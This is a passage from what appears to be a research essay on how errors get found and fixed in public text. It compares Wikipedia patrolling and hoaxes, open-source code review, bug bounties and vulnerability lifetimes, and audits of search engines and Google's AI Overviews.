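Hoaxes can survive even close inspection. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never took place, appeared in July 2007. *Hoaxes draw media attention* (Kolbe, 2013) recounts that Wikipedia's reviewers approved it as a "Good Article" that October, and it kept the label for about five years. An article on Jar'Edo Wens, an Aboriginal god invented by an anonymous Australian, lasted almost ten years. Someone corrected its grammar in 2006, and someone else noted its lack of sources about three years later. In November 2014 an anonymous user who had looked for the god in books on Aboriginal religion tagged the article as a possible hoax, and an administrator deleted it the following March. Kumar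 and colleagues found other hoaxes that people had missed by running their program over old versions of Wikipedia, so the true share that lasts for years must be higher than 1 percent.

Planting errors misleads real readers, which limits what such experiments can test. Kohs estimated that more than 100,000 people saw his false claim about volcanic rock, which was on a page that patients might well consult. Some errors were also hard to remove. After Kohs had corrected eight of the articles, an administrator blocked his account, and another editor began restoring the errors on the principle that a blocked user's edits should be reversed on sight. Magnus avoided most of the harm by planting errors about the hobbies of dead philosophers. But it would be unethical to put a wrong methotrexate dose on Wikipedia to see how long it lasts, so the experiments provide almost no direct evidence about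 errors that could kill someone. Editors might well check a drug's dosing section more closely than the details of a philosopher's social life.

### How many people saw the damage

The number of people who read an error matters more than how long it lasts. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated how many people saw damaged articles between September 2002 and October 2006. They identified damage by finding edits that restored an article exactly to an earlier version and had a comment that mentioned vandalism or came from a repair tool. To estimate how many people had seen each damaged version, they took the article's traffic from a month of 2007 server records and scaled it to the size of Wikipedia's audience when that version was live. When human judges checked a sample, about 77 percent of the versions labeled as damaged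 were actually damaged, and the method had detected 62 percent of the damaged versions.

This gave 2.1 million incidents. Editors repaired 42 percent of them within one estimated view, so almost nobody saw the damage. Eleven percent lasted beyond 100 views, and 0.75 percent (15,756 incidents) lasted beyond 1,000. Over the whole period, 188 million of 51 billion article views showed a damaged page, about one in 270. By October 2006 the rate had risen to about one in 150.

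If readers had done this repair work and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fixing the damage they saw, as in the methotrexate calculation, about 37 percent of incidents would have lasted beyond 1,000 views. The actual share was fifty times smaller. Either the average visitor is far more likely to fix damage than that calculation assumes, or people who went looking for damage made most of the repairs.

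The worst case in the data makes the first explanation hard to believe. On January 30, 2006, someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", which was the top Google result for that word. It stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views, though noticing an empty article takes no expertise. If each view was an independent chance of repair, the chance per view was very probably below one in 40,000. The same reasoning gives a chance below about one in 33,000 for Kohs's volcanic rock, although many visitors to that page never reached the sentence. Priedhorsky and colleagues pointed out that people edited "Message" only about once every 19 days, so its tens of thousands of visitors may not have included a single Wikipedia editor. Across all articles, they found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed a page and how often anyone edited it.

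Therefore, no single value of p can describe Wikipedia. Patrollers remove the damage they see almost at once, but damage that only passing readers see can stay up for an enormous number of views. The volunteer's dilemma described in the theory section may partly explain this, since each visitor to a blank page could assume that somebody else would restore it. A simpler explanation is that most visitors did not know how to restore the page or did not know they were allowed to.

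Hoax articles offer another test of the model. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that if the chance of discovery per view is constant, hoaxes should collect about the same number of views before someone catches them, however long that takes. They found instead that longer-lived hoaxes had more views in total. This test is weaker than it looks, because even with a constant chance per view, a hoax that happens to escape notice for longer will also collect more views. The small effect of traffic is more telling. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation between daily views and survival time was only −0.23. About 375 hoaxes collected more than 1,000 views, and 24 collected more than 10,000.

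The estimate of 42 percent repaired within one view also overstates how quickly Wikipedia corrects errors, because the data included only errors that someone repaired. Judges who classified a sample of this repaired damage found nonsense in 53 percent of incidents, offensive text in 28 percent and misinformation in 20 percent. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought misinformation might be the most harmful kind, since neither software nor most visitors could detect it. One editor, presumably meaning well, had changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only "inside" made sense in that article, and only a reader with good Japanese could tell. Swapping "weekly" for "daily" is a similar change.

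### Pages that go wrong without an edit

Vandalism and planted errors begin with an edit, which leaves a timestamped entry in the article's public edit history. An article can also become unreliable without being edited, when a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a scientific paper that the article still cites as evidence.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, matched a database of retractions against English Wikipedia and found 1,181 citations to retracted papers. Editors had added 336 with a mention of the retraction, 608 before the retraction, and 237 after it without a warning. From the last two groups, the researchers excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction and tracked the remaining 762. They measured the time from when a paper was both cited and retracted until someone removed the citation or added a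 warning to the article's text. The median was 1,344 days (3.68 years). By October 2024, when the data end, 278 citations were still uncorrected.

The median delay was 228 days for citations in the physical sciences, 2,720 days in the life sciences and 1,846 days, or about five years, in the health sciences, where a wrong answer is most likely to hurt someone. Retracted papers in the health sciences were more than three times as likely as other papers in that field to appear on Wikipedia.

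Readers did not necessarily see false statements throughout the five-year delays, since a sentence may be true even if the paper behind it is worthless. Only about half of the citations were to papers retracted for fraud or error, and others had problems such as disputed authorship. The researchers also did not count a notice in an article's reference list as a correction, because many readers never look there. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, noted that retracted papers make up less than 0.1 percent of the 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Haohan Shi, the study's lead author, replied that the share is low because retractions are rare everywhere. Both are right, but Shi's point matters more here because the question is what happens to an error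 once it exists.

Finding these errors takes no expertise, because publishers announce retractions and anyone can look them up. But the announcement appears on a journal's website, and nothing changes on the Wikipedia page to alert the editors who watch it. The study's results are consistent with this explanation. Once a program called RetractionBot had marked a citation in the reference list, the rate of correction was 2.34 times as high, the largest effect of any factor the researchers examined. The number of people who had edited the article made no significant difference, though the study did not count readers. Articles in more of Wikipedia's subject categories were corrected faster, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because experienced editors use categories to find pages that need work. Citations to heavily cited papers took longer to correct, possibly because editors hesitate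 to challenge a famous source. These are all associations in historical records, so other differences between the articles could account for part of them.

If a false statement stays on Wikipedia long enough, other publications can repeat it and then be cited as evidence for it. In July 2008 someone added to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia then cited a 2010 Telegraph article as proof of it. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014), the name came off the page only after a magazine article had exposed its origin. An editor who checked the nickname in 2011 would have found it in a national newspaper and accepted it. This is the shared blind spot described in the theory section, except that here the faulty page created it.

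Ordinary readers may matter most for errors like these. Wikipedia keeps a list of citogenesis incidents, in which other publications repeat a false claim from Wikipedia and are then cited as sources for it. One incident involves the release date of the Casio F-91W digital watch. From March 2009 the article gave the date as 1991, two years too late, and the BBC, The Guardian and Bloomberg repeated it. Vintage watch enthusiasts got it corrected in June 2019, a decade after the error appeared. A patroller would have had no reason to suspect a ten-year-old date that three major news organizations had repeated, but the enthusiasts could recognize the error because they knew about the watch from elsewhere.

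### Who does the correcting

Wikipedia's volunteers work mainly from lists of changes. A public page shows every edit to every article as it happens, and a watchlist shows editors the changes to articles they have chosen to follow. Each article also has a history page, where anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019), a research review, names the volunteers who patrol these changes as the site's main defense against disinformation.

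| Who checks | What they look at | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vandalism bots | Each new edit, for signs such as obscenities or mass deletion | False statements in ordinary language |
| Patrollers of recent changes | New edits to any article | Plausible claims, and anything that gets past the first few hours |
| New-page patrollers | Each new article | Hoaxes that look like proper articles |
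| Editors with watchlists | New edits to articles they care about | Articles nobody watches, and pages that go wrong without an edit |
| Ordinary readers | The text itself | Most errors, and they seldom fix the ones they notice |

The person who removed the Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas claims was a typical patroller, whose profile page said he mostly did vandal patrol and minor edits. Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* reports that editors on this kind of patrol fixed 20 to 25 percent of everything Magnus planted, or about half of all the removals. Luck also plays a part. Magnus's claim that David Hume wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol had survived for almost 52 hours when a vandal filled part of the same article with sexual nonsense. The editor who cleaned that up noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later and asked for a citation.

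Bots do much of the routine work of removing vandalism. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the share of page views showing damage grew exponentially until mid-2006, when anti-vandalism bots came into wide use, and then dropped sharply. They thought the bots had probably halted the growth, but that it was too early to tell how long the effect would last. Shi and colleagues cite a later study which found that when one such bot stopped working, editors took nearly twice as long to undo malicious changes.

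Wikipedia relies on a fairly small number of editors. In 2015, English Wikipedia had 4.8 million pages and about 12,000 veteran editors, according to the Washington Post article, or about 400 pages per veteran editor. By 2006, the most active 0.1 percent of editors, about 4,200 people, had written 44 percent of the words visitors read, counting each word every time someone viewed it.

This suggests that visible records of changes, together with the power to undo them, may matter more than the number of readers. Two classes at George Mason University provide an informal comparison. In 2008, students in the first class invented a pirate, Edward Owens, and wrote a Wikipedia article about him. The Morning News' *Here There Be Monsters* recounts that the hoax was still intact in December, when the students themselves confessed to it. A later class wrote Wikipedia articles to support another invented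 story, which they posted on the discussion site Reddit in 2012. According to Slashdot's *GMU prof teaches how to falsify Wikipedia and get caught*, a Reddit user challenged the story after 26 minutes. The user was suspicious because of how new the Wikipedia articles were, which anyone can check, rather than because of their text. The two stories differed in many other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself. Records also don't always help. The editor who restored Kohs's falsehoods was working from a list of changes too, but paid attention to who had made them rather than whether they were true.

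If a small group does most of the correcting, then losing casual readers to chatbots should do less immediate damage to Wikipedia than the theory section's last calculation implies. Patrollers would still see someone add "daily" to the methotrexate page even if only a tenth of the usual visitors came. The greater harm would come from losing future editors and people like the watch enthusiasts, who catch what patrollers miss. Priedhorsky and colleagues warned that turnover is inevitable and that Wikipedia must keep recruiting newcomers, which becomes harder as its traffic falls.

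The same evidence suggests that publishing AI answers would do little to correct errors if readers could only read them, as with Grokipedia at launch. A Wikipedia patroller compares a new version with an old one already checked by others, and can restore the old one in seconds. A chatbot's reply is entirely new, so there is no checked version to compare it with or restore. A provider's staff could still patrol stored replies without showing them to other users.

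The volume of AI replies makes them hard to check this way. Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that about 28,000 volunteers, each giving five minutes a day, could look at each of Wikipedia's 280,000 daily edits once for 30 seconds. The same check would take about 17 million people if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received just one reply a week, so a provider would have to examine a sample or leave most of the reading to software.

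## Public code review and bug hunting

Open-source software is the other large body of text that strangers correct for one another. Anyone can read the source code, and the project's history records who changed each line and when. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people test a program and work on it, somebody will soon understand almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel.

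Public code review works only if more people searching the same software find more bugs, and if publishing the code gets people to search it. There is fairly good evidence that more searchers help, but much weaker evidence that publication attracts them.

### What bounty hunters find

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used payment records up to February 2016 from 35 public programs on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for companies. The number of bugs found in a program grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. Twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs, and ten times as many researchers found about 12.6 times as many.

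In the detection model, the number of distinct bugs found should level off as the crowd grows, because later searchers mostly find bugs that someone has already reported. The number did not level off in these programs, so they probably had many more bugs than their researchers could find.

Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one program. After each find, a researcher's chance of finding another bug in that program fell faster than the rewards rose, so researchers moved on to newer programs. Existing programs each received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for each additional program launched that month. Maillart and colleagues explain the limit with an older theory that every tester has slightly different skills and habits, and so tries inputs that nobody else would. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than on keeping those who have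 already done well.

The number of bugs found each week also fell as programs aged, dropping to about 40 percent of its earlier level with each tenfold increase in age. The decline was gentler than on Wikipedia, where editors removed almost none of Magnus's false claims after the first eight hours. Some programs didn't follow this pattern. Twitter's weekly count stayed nearly constant, and the count for VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

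These correlations do not prove that adding researchers causes more bugs to be found. Researchers choose programs where bugs are plentiful and the pay is good, so a badly written service would attract many researchers and produce many reports even if each extra person contributed little. The data also consist of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are apparently missing from the count. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs must rise to some extent with the number of people. It is also unknown how many bugs were left.

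Bounties are also weak evidence about open code, because they often cover running services whose source code the company keeps secret. Hunters send the service unusual inputs and examine its responses. Outsiders can test a chatbot in much the same way, without seeing its inner workings or anyone else's conversations, as long as the error also appears in the replies they get.

### Who checks public code

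In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on a version of the Linux kernel. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Millar (2022), in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software*, takes this to mean that collaboration itself creates vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams later found a similar pattern in two other open-source programs, with the dividing line at six developers.

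The result is weaker evidence against Raymond than it seems. A developer who changes a file is not necessarily checking the rest of it, and the files that many people change tend to be large and complicated. Known vulnerabilities are also only the ones somebody has found, so a thoroughly searched file can appear more vulnerable than a neglected one. A later study by Meneely examined the question more directly by counting the developers who had reviewed each file in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Files with more reviewers were still more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for size, but files whose reviewers had worked on security fixes before were less likely to be. However, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of more than three thousand open-source projects which concluded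 that code review reduces security bugs.

In this kind of code review, other developers read a proposed change, comment on it, and approve or reject it before it enters the project. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared successful and failed reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They searched about 405,000 reviews for security-related words, read the promising ones, and found 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They then traced defects discovered later to the changes that introduced them, and identified 374 reviews that had missed a defect.

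The number of reviewers made no measurable difference to the odds of catching a defect. The odds ratio was 1.04, where 1 means no effect, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Reviewers did better when the review took longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when the change was a bug fix, which multiplied the odds by 4.55. They did worse when the change was spread over many directories. Reviewers who had done the most reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a defect, perhaps because they were tired or hurried.

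The kind of defect mattered a great deal:

| Defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers caught defects visible in a few lines and missed those they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of it. The table does not show what share of all defects reviewers miss, because Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed defects separately. The study also does not show what a crowd could catch, because a change normally has only a few reviewers.

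Missing unchecked input is the more surprising failure, because developers do not need deep security expertise to spot it. In an experiment to find out why they miss it, Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations, without mentioning security. One version put whatever a user typed straight into a database command, a textbook flaw called SQL injection, and 52 of the 80 participants who reviewed it found the flaw. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one, and only 14 of 66 participants noticed.

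Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 people found the flaw, but 60 never did. Some said they had been looking at programming style or correctness the first time. Others mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

About one in five reviewers found even the harder flaw, roughly two hundred times the one-in-a-thousand rate that the methotrexate example assumed for readers of a web page. Five such reviewers working independently would have about a 70 percent chance of catching it. But these reviewers had been asked to check a short piece of code and had agreed to, while a published file is available to millions of people who haven't been asked to check it.

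### Four years in plain sight

Vulnerabilities in public code can go unfixed for years, longer than would be expected if many people were searching for them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated lifetimes for more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. The average was about four years overall, about two in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The Linux average of 4.7 years is close to Jon Corbet's earlier estimate of about five years, which the kernel developer Kees Cook described and updated in *Security bug lifetime* (2016).

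The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as a constant chance of discovery would produce. Each year, developers fixed about 22 percent of the vulnerabilities still in the code, whether they were one year old or eight. This fits the detection model much better than Wikipedia's record does. People evidently keep searching old code, though slowly, whereas nobody may be looking for a false claim that gets past Wikipedia's patrollers. The figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so the flaws still in the code could last much longer.

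The average age of flaws at repair rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought this was probably because developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had been clearing out old flaws faster than they added new ones, the shape of the distribution should have changed, but it stayed the same. The difference between Chromium and OpenSSL is hard to interpret because flaw lifetimes closely follow the age of a project's code. Chromium's may be short partly because its developers replace code more often.

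Fuzzing, an automated search in which one program feeds another huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash, became common in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux to rise at first, as fuzzers found old bugs, and then to fall, but they saw neither change. A researcher used fuzzing to find a batch of flaws in the Linux code for USB devices in 2017, and found another batch there in 2019. Two of the longest-lived flaws in the data were USB flaws, each about 13 years old, that a fuzzer had discovered.

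### Heartbleed

Millar calls Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a prime example of the risk in open-source libraries. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL to protect passwords and payments. Two computers could check that their encrypted connection was still open by exchanging a short message called a heartbeat. One computer sent some text and a number giving its length, and the other sent the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the text's actual length. An attacker could send a single letter, give its length as 64,000 characters, and get back the letter along with tens of thousands of characters from the server's adjacent memory. These characters sometimes included passwords or the secret keys that protected the server's traffic.

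The fix compared the stated length with the actual one. Anyone could have read the faulty code, and the mistake took up only a few lines, but it was a failure to check input, a kind of mistake the Chromium OS reviewers also usually missed. The lines look correct unless the reader asks what would happen if the sender gave a false length, much as Braz's participants had to imagine an employee entering a negative number.

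An outside contributor wrote the code, one of OpenSSL's developers reviewed it, and the project released it in March 2012. The flaw became public in April 2014, after a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently. By then OpenSSL had a huge number of users but only a handful of developers. Nobody records who reads a public code file, but an easily fixed mistake survived in this one for about two years, which suggests that few people had read it. That inference is reasonable because companies could install OpenSSL without opening the source code, just as 120,000 people could visit Wikipedia's blank "Message" page without restoring it.

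Heartbleed went undetected in OpenSSL for two years, less than a third as long as the project's average vulnerability. The people who found it were professionals looking for security flaws, not users who happened to notice something odd. They could look because the code was public, but Linus's law ("given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow") should probably be applied only to reviewers like them.

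### AI systems as readers

Language models can now do much of this searching. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described an early flood of AI-written reports that were polite, confident and false. One named a function that does not exist and included an invented debugging session for a crash that does not happen. Such reports took almost no effort to send, but the people who maintain curl had to investigate each one. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne.

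The reports then improved, but their number did not fall. By the autumn, Stenberg was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, few of them invented. He considered AI great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem. Assessing a report takes the maintainers hours or days, and a better report takes longer because they can't dismiss it at a glance. The reports rarely include a fix. Curl had already gone through human reviews, audits and constant fuzzing, and Stenberg calls it one of the most scrutinized programs in the world. If AI still finds many bugs there, a lot of them were not easy for earlier reviewers to find.

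Other projects have the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. Popularity brings a project more bad reports as well as the useful readers it was expected to attract.

Some companies now try to sort AI findings before they contact maintainers. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, November 2026). If "thousands" means at least two thousand, at most about one finding in twenty became a report, though some of the others may have been duplicates. Anthropic offers a free scanner that sends maintainers a proposed fix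 with each report (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026).

Finding bugs in the Linux kernel was already easier than fixing them. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 research efforts and tools, divides the handling of a kernel bug into discovery, diagnosis, writing a fix, testing it and adding it to the kernel. Only discovery is fully automated. Google's syzbot fuzzes the kernel around the clock and has reported tens of thousands of bugs, more than the maintainers can handle. Of the fixes for 6,946 syzbot bugs, at least 4.1 percent repaired an earlier fix.

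AI therefore reduces the need for a crowd to notice mistakes, but not the need for people who can judge a report and act on it. It also cannot fully replace a varied crowd. The bounty hunters were useful partly because they differed from one another, whereas people who all run one model tend to miss the same bugs. Stenberg gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code. Using different models, or giving the same model different instructions, may restore some of the variety.

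AI code review depends on a fixed text, just as human review does. When an AI system reports a flaw in curl, it can name the version and the line, so a maintainer can open the same line and try to trigger the fault. Checking a report is harder when the fault does not repeat reliably. Some kernel bugs appear only when several tasks run in a particular order. Bai and colleagues found that 44.7 percent of reports on these bugs came without a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug again, compared with 22.4 percent for other bugs. A chatbot's one-off errors are also hard to repeat. Kernel developers can still study the unchanged code to work out what must have happened, but they cannot study a chatbot's reply unless someone stored a copy.

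The fixed text does not have to be public, and researchers have tried using AI systems to grade stored chats. Publishing also carries a security risk. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. Projects used to keep the details quiet while they prepared a fix, and Madhavapeddy argues that this now gives them less time. A public list of wrong drug doses would help attackers much less, though a list of questions that reliably mislead a chatbot might help someone who wanted to mislead people.

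### Where the comparison with AI answers breaks down

A recurring error in an AI assistant resembles a bug in a widely used library, because one good report can help everyone the error affects. The bounty results suggest that a provider could pay outsiders to hunt for such errors and should look for people with different backgrounds, such as pharmacists and immigration lawyers. Outsiders must be able to reproduce the error and the provider must respond, but the provider need not publish every answer, because bounty hunters report privately to the company.

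But an answer is more like a program's output than its source code. Nobody reviews every page a web server sends out, because it is easier to review the code that generates the pages. A chatbot's answers are generated by a model, which consists of billions of numbers. A pharmacist can't open it, find the line with "daily" and change it to "weekly". Reviewers have to judge a model mainly by its behavior, as bounty hunters judge a closed service, and we can learn little about how well that works from studies of people reading code.

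After fixing a bug, software developers can also add an automated test that fails if the bug returns, and run it on every later version. A provider could do the same for methotrexate by asking its chatbot about the dose in a thousand different ways after each update. This works because the right answer is known. Bai and colleagues point out that automated bug discovery works in the kernel because a crash is an unmistakable sign of failure. A chatbot does not crash when it misjudges whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit, and the person best placed to recognize the error may be a caseworker who never sees the reply.

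Someone reporting a bug in curl can name the release in which it appears, and the project's history shows which change caused it, whereas a chatbot user can rarely tell which version produced a reply. Once a fix exists, though, the chatbot provider has the advantage, because its fix reaches every user at once. Developers of public code may have to add a fix to several versions separately. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discussed security fixes that developers had made in a project's main code but not in the released versions that people use. Bai and colleagues describe a three-line kernel fix that developers had to port to seven older versions.

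Reuse is probably the most important difference between public code and a chatbot's reply, because it determines whether checking is worth anyone's time. According to Millar, applications commonly use thirty or more libraries, which can make up to 80 percent of their code. A researcher who spends a month on one library may therefore protect millions of people, while someone who spends ten minutes on a one-off error in a chatbot's reply can protect only the person who received it.

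Code that an assistant writes for a programmer is an exception, because it becomes public if the programmer submits it to an open-source project. There it is a fixed text with a version history, tests and reviewers. The same maintainers who are sorting the AI bug reports must then check it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from writers at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that coding tools add to this work while many projects lack reliable funding.

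## Audits of search engines and AI search answers

In a *search audit*, outside researchers send controlled queries to a search engine or AI assistant and compare or grade the results, much as bounty hunters test closed services. Some audits measure how much results vary between users, which matters because reporting a mistake helps other people most when they received the same one. Others measure how often answers are wrong, or whether the pages an answer cites support it. An auditor who already knows how often methotrexate should be taken will immediately recognize "daily" as a mistake, so a few auditors could in principle catch as many mistakes as thousands of ordinary readers.

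### Separating personalization from noise

Two people who search for the same words may get different results even if the search engine knows nothing about either of them. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, listed the causes of such differences that they had to rule out. Search companies constantly update their index of web pages, and their data centers may hold slightly different copies of it. The companies also run experiments that show altered results to some users. On Google, one search could also affect the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got results about the chain's Hawaiian store, an effect that disappeared after ten minutes.

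The researchers dealt with these causes by creating accounts that differed in only one respect. To test whether a user's sex mattered, they used a male account, a female account and one marked "other", plus a second female account as a control. They sent the same query from all four accounts at the same moment, from the same small block of internet addresses and to the same data center, then waited 11 minutes before the next query. The two female accounts were identical, so any difference between their results was noise, and the researchers counted only differences beyond that level as personalization. For example, if the two female accounts disagreed on 5 percent of results and the male and female accounts on 8 percent, personalization would explain about 3 percentage points.

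They also measured personalization for real users by paying 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to let their browsers run 80 searches. Each time, two accounts with almost no history sent the same query in parallel. On average, personalization changed 11.7 percent of results on Google and 15.8 percent on Bing, beyond the differences between those two accounts. It affected the top of the page less than the bottom. Searches for shops such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalized on Google, while "what is gout" and "what is lupus" were among the least. Of the factors tested with artificial accounts, which included age, sex and browsing history, only location and being logged in made a measurable difference.

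Hannák and colleagues collected these results in 2012 and 2013, and Google has changed a great deal since. At the time, people who looked up the same fact about a disease saw nearly the same list of pages.

Election searches in 2020 varied more. Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, ran 150 artificial users in 25 US cities for more than three months. Some regularly visited liberal websites, some conservative ones and some neither, and all of them searched for the same election terms every day. The researchers compared the results for each pair of users with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The mean was 0.58, so a typical pair shared about six of eight websites. Google favored local news sites and sites the user had visited before, but did not generally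 favor sites that shared the user's politics.

The 0.58 is not comparable with the 11.7 percent because it includes differences from every cause, including noise. It also counts two different articles from one newspaper as a match. In both studies, the results were links to public pages. Two voters with different lists could still read the same article, and anyone who found a mistake in it could tell its publisher. An AI Overview adds its own text above those links, so auditors have had to examine that text as well as which pages it lists.

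### Two answers on one page

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84 percent of them. On 322 pages, Google also showed a featured snippet, an older kind of answer box that quotes a passage from one web page. The researchers found the two boxes inconsistent with each other on about 33 percent of these pages.

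Only 1.8 percent of pairs, about six, contradicted each other outright, as when one box called something safe and the other called it unsafe. In 18.7 percent the boxes gave different numbers, and in 11.8 percent they differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or whether to ask a doctor first. The researchers did not check the boxes against a medical reference, so either box in a pair could have been the faulty one, and the results don't mean that a third of the overviews were wrong. The researchers graded every pair by hand, and on a test sample three coders reached an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is acceptable for such a judgment, but another team might well have counted somewhat more or fewer inconsistent pairs.

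A parent who sees only an overview misses the warning that two conflicting numbers would give. The audit also found 157 overviews in the code of some pages that Google had generated but hidden from view. Hidden overviews agreed with a snippet on the same page only 31 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for visible overviews, and they often included anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Google was evidently filtering out some of its weaker answers before anyone read them, a form of correction that doesn't depend on readers.

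### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Links make an answer more trustworthy only if the linked pages support it. Two 2026 audits of AI Overviews checked whether the linked pages supported the answers and got very different results.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each with the text of the cited pages, and found 11.0 percent unsupported. Most of these, 7.0 percent of all claims, did not appear in the cited pages. The pages contradicted another 2.7 percent and were inconsistent with one another on 1.4 percent. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, though according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would only loop around it. Human annotators checked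 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with two. In both, the model had marked an unsupported claim as supported, so the true share of unsupported claims may be slightly above 11 percent.

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. A program called HallOumi checked whether the sources cited for each statement supported it. It found support for only 47.1 percent of the statements, but it was too strict. When people graded 100 statements, they disagreed with the program on 19, and in 16 of those cases they saw support it had missed. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 percent, with a margin of error from 45.3 to 68.6 percent. In one unsupported statement, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head,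 which none of the cited pages advised.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, about half on sports | Health questions, typically about 31 words long |
| Searches that produced an overview | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| What the grader compared each claim with | All the pages the overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |
| Agreement between grader and people | 95.6%, weighted by how common each verdict was | 81% |
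| Claims with support | 89.0% | 56.7% after correction |

The gap between 89 and 57 percent probably reflects differences in subject and grading more than in question difficulty. It doesn't mean that overviews got worse between April and September. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their harder questions, but in their own data, support before correction fell only from 52.2 percent on the simplest questions to 46.3 percent on the most complex. A claim passes the test used by Xu and colleagues if it appears on any of an overview's eight cited pages, even if the link beside it leads to a different page, where a reader checking the claim would not find it.

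Unlike the other figure, the health figure excludes factual statements for which Google gave no source, which made up 20.8 percent of all statements in that audit. About 9 percent of the health overviews cited no sources, and this share was highest, at 17.6 percent, for questions the researchers classed as high-risk.

An answer can be supported by its sources and still be wrong. HealthBench includes physician-written criteria for what a good answer should contain and which errors it should avoid. For 2,065 of the questions that produced overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, such as the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. In 22.2 percent of these cases, about 460, the overview made at least one such claim. The rate would probably be lower for health searches in general, since these were questions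 where a physician foresaw a particular danger. Overviews did much better on emergencies, sending people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9 percent of 413 cases.

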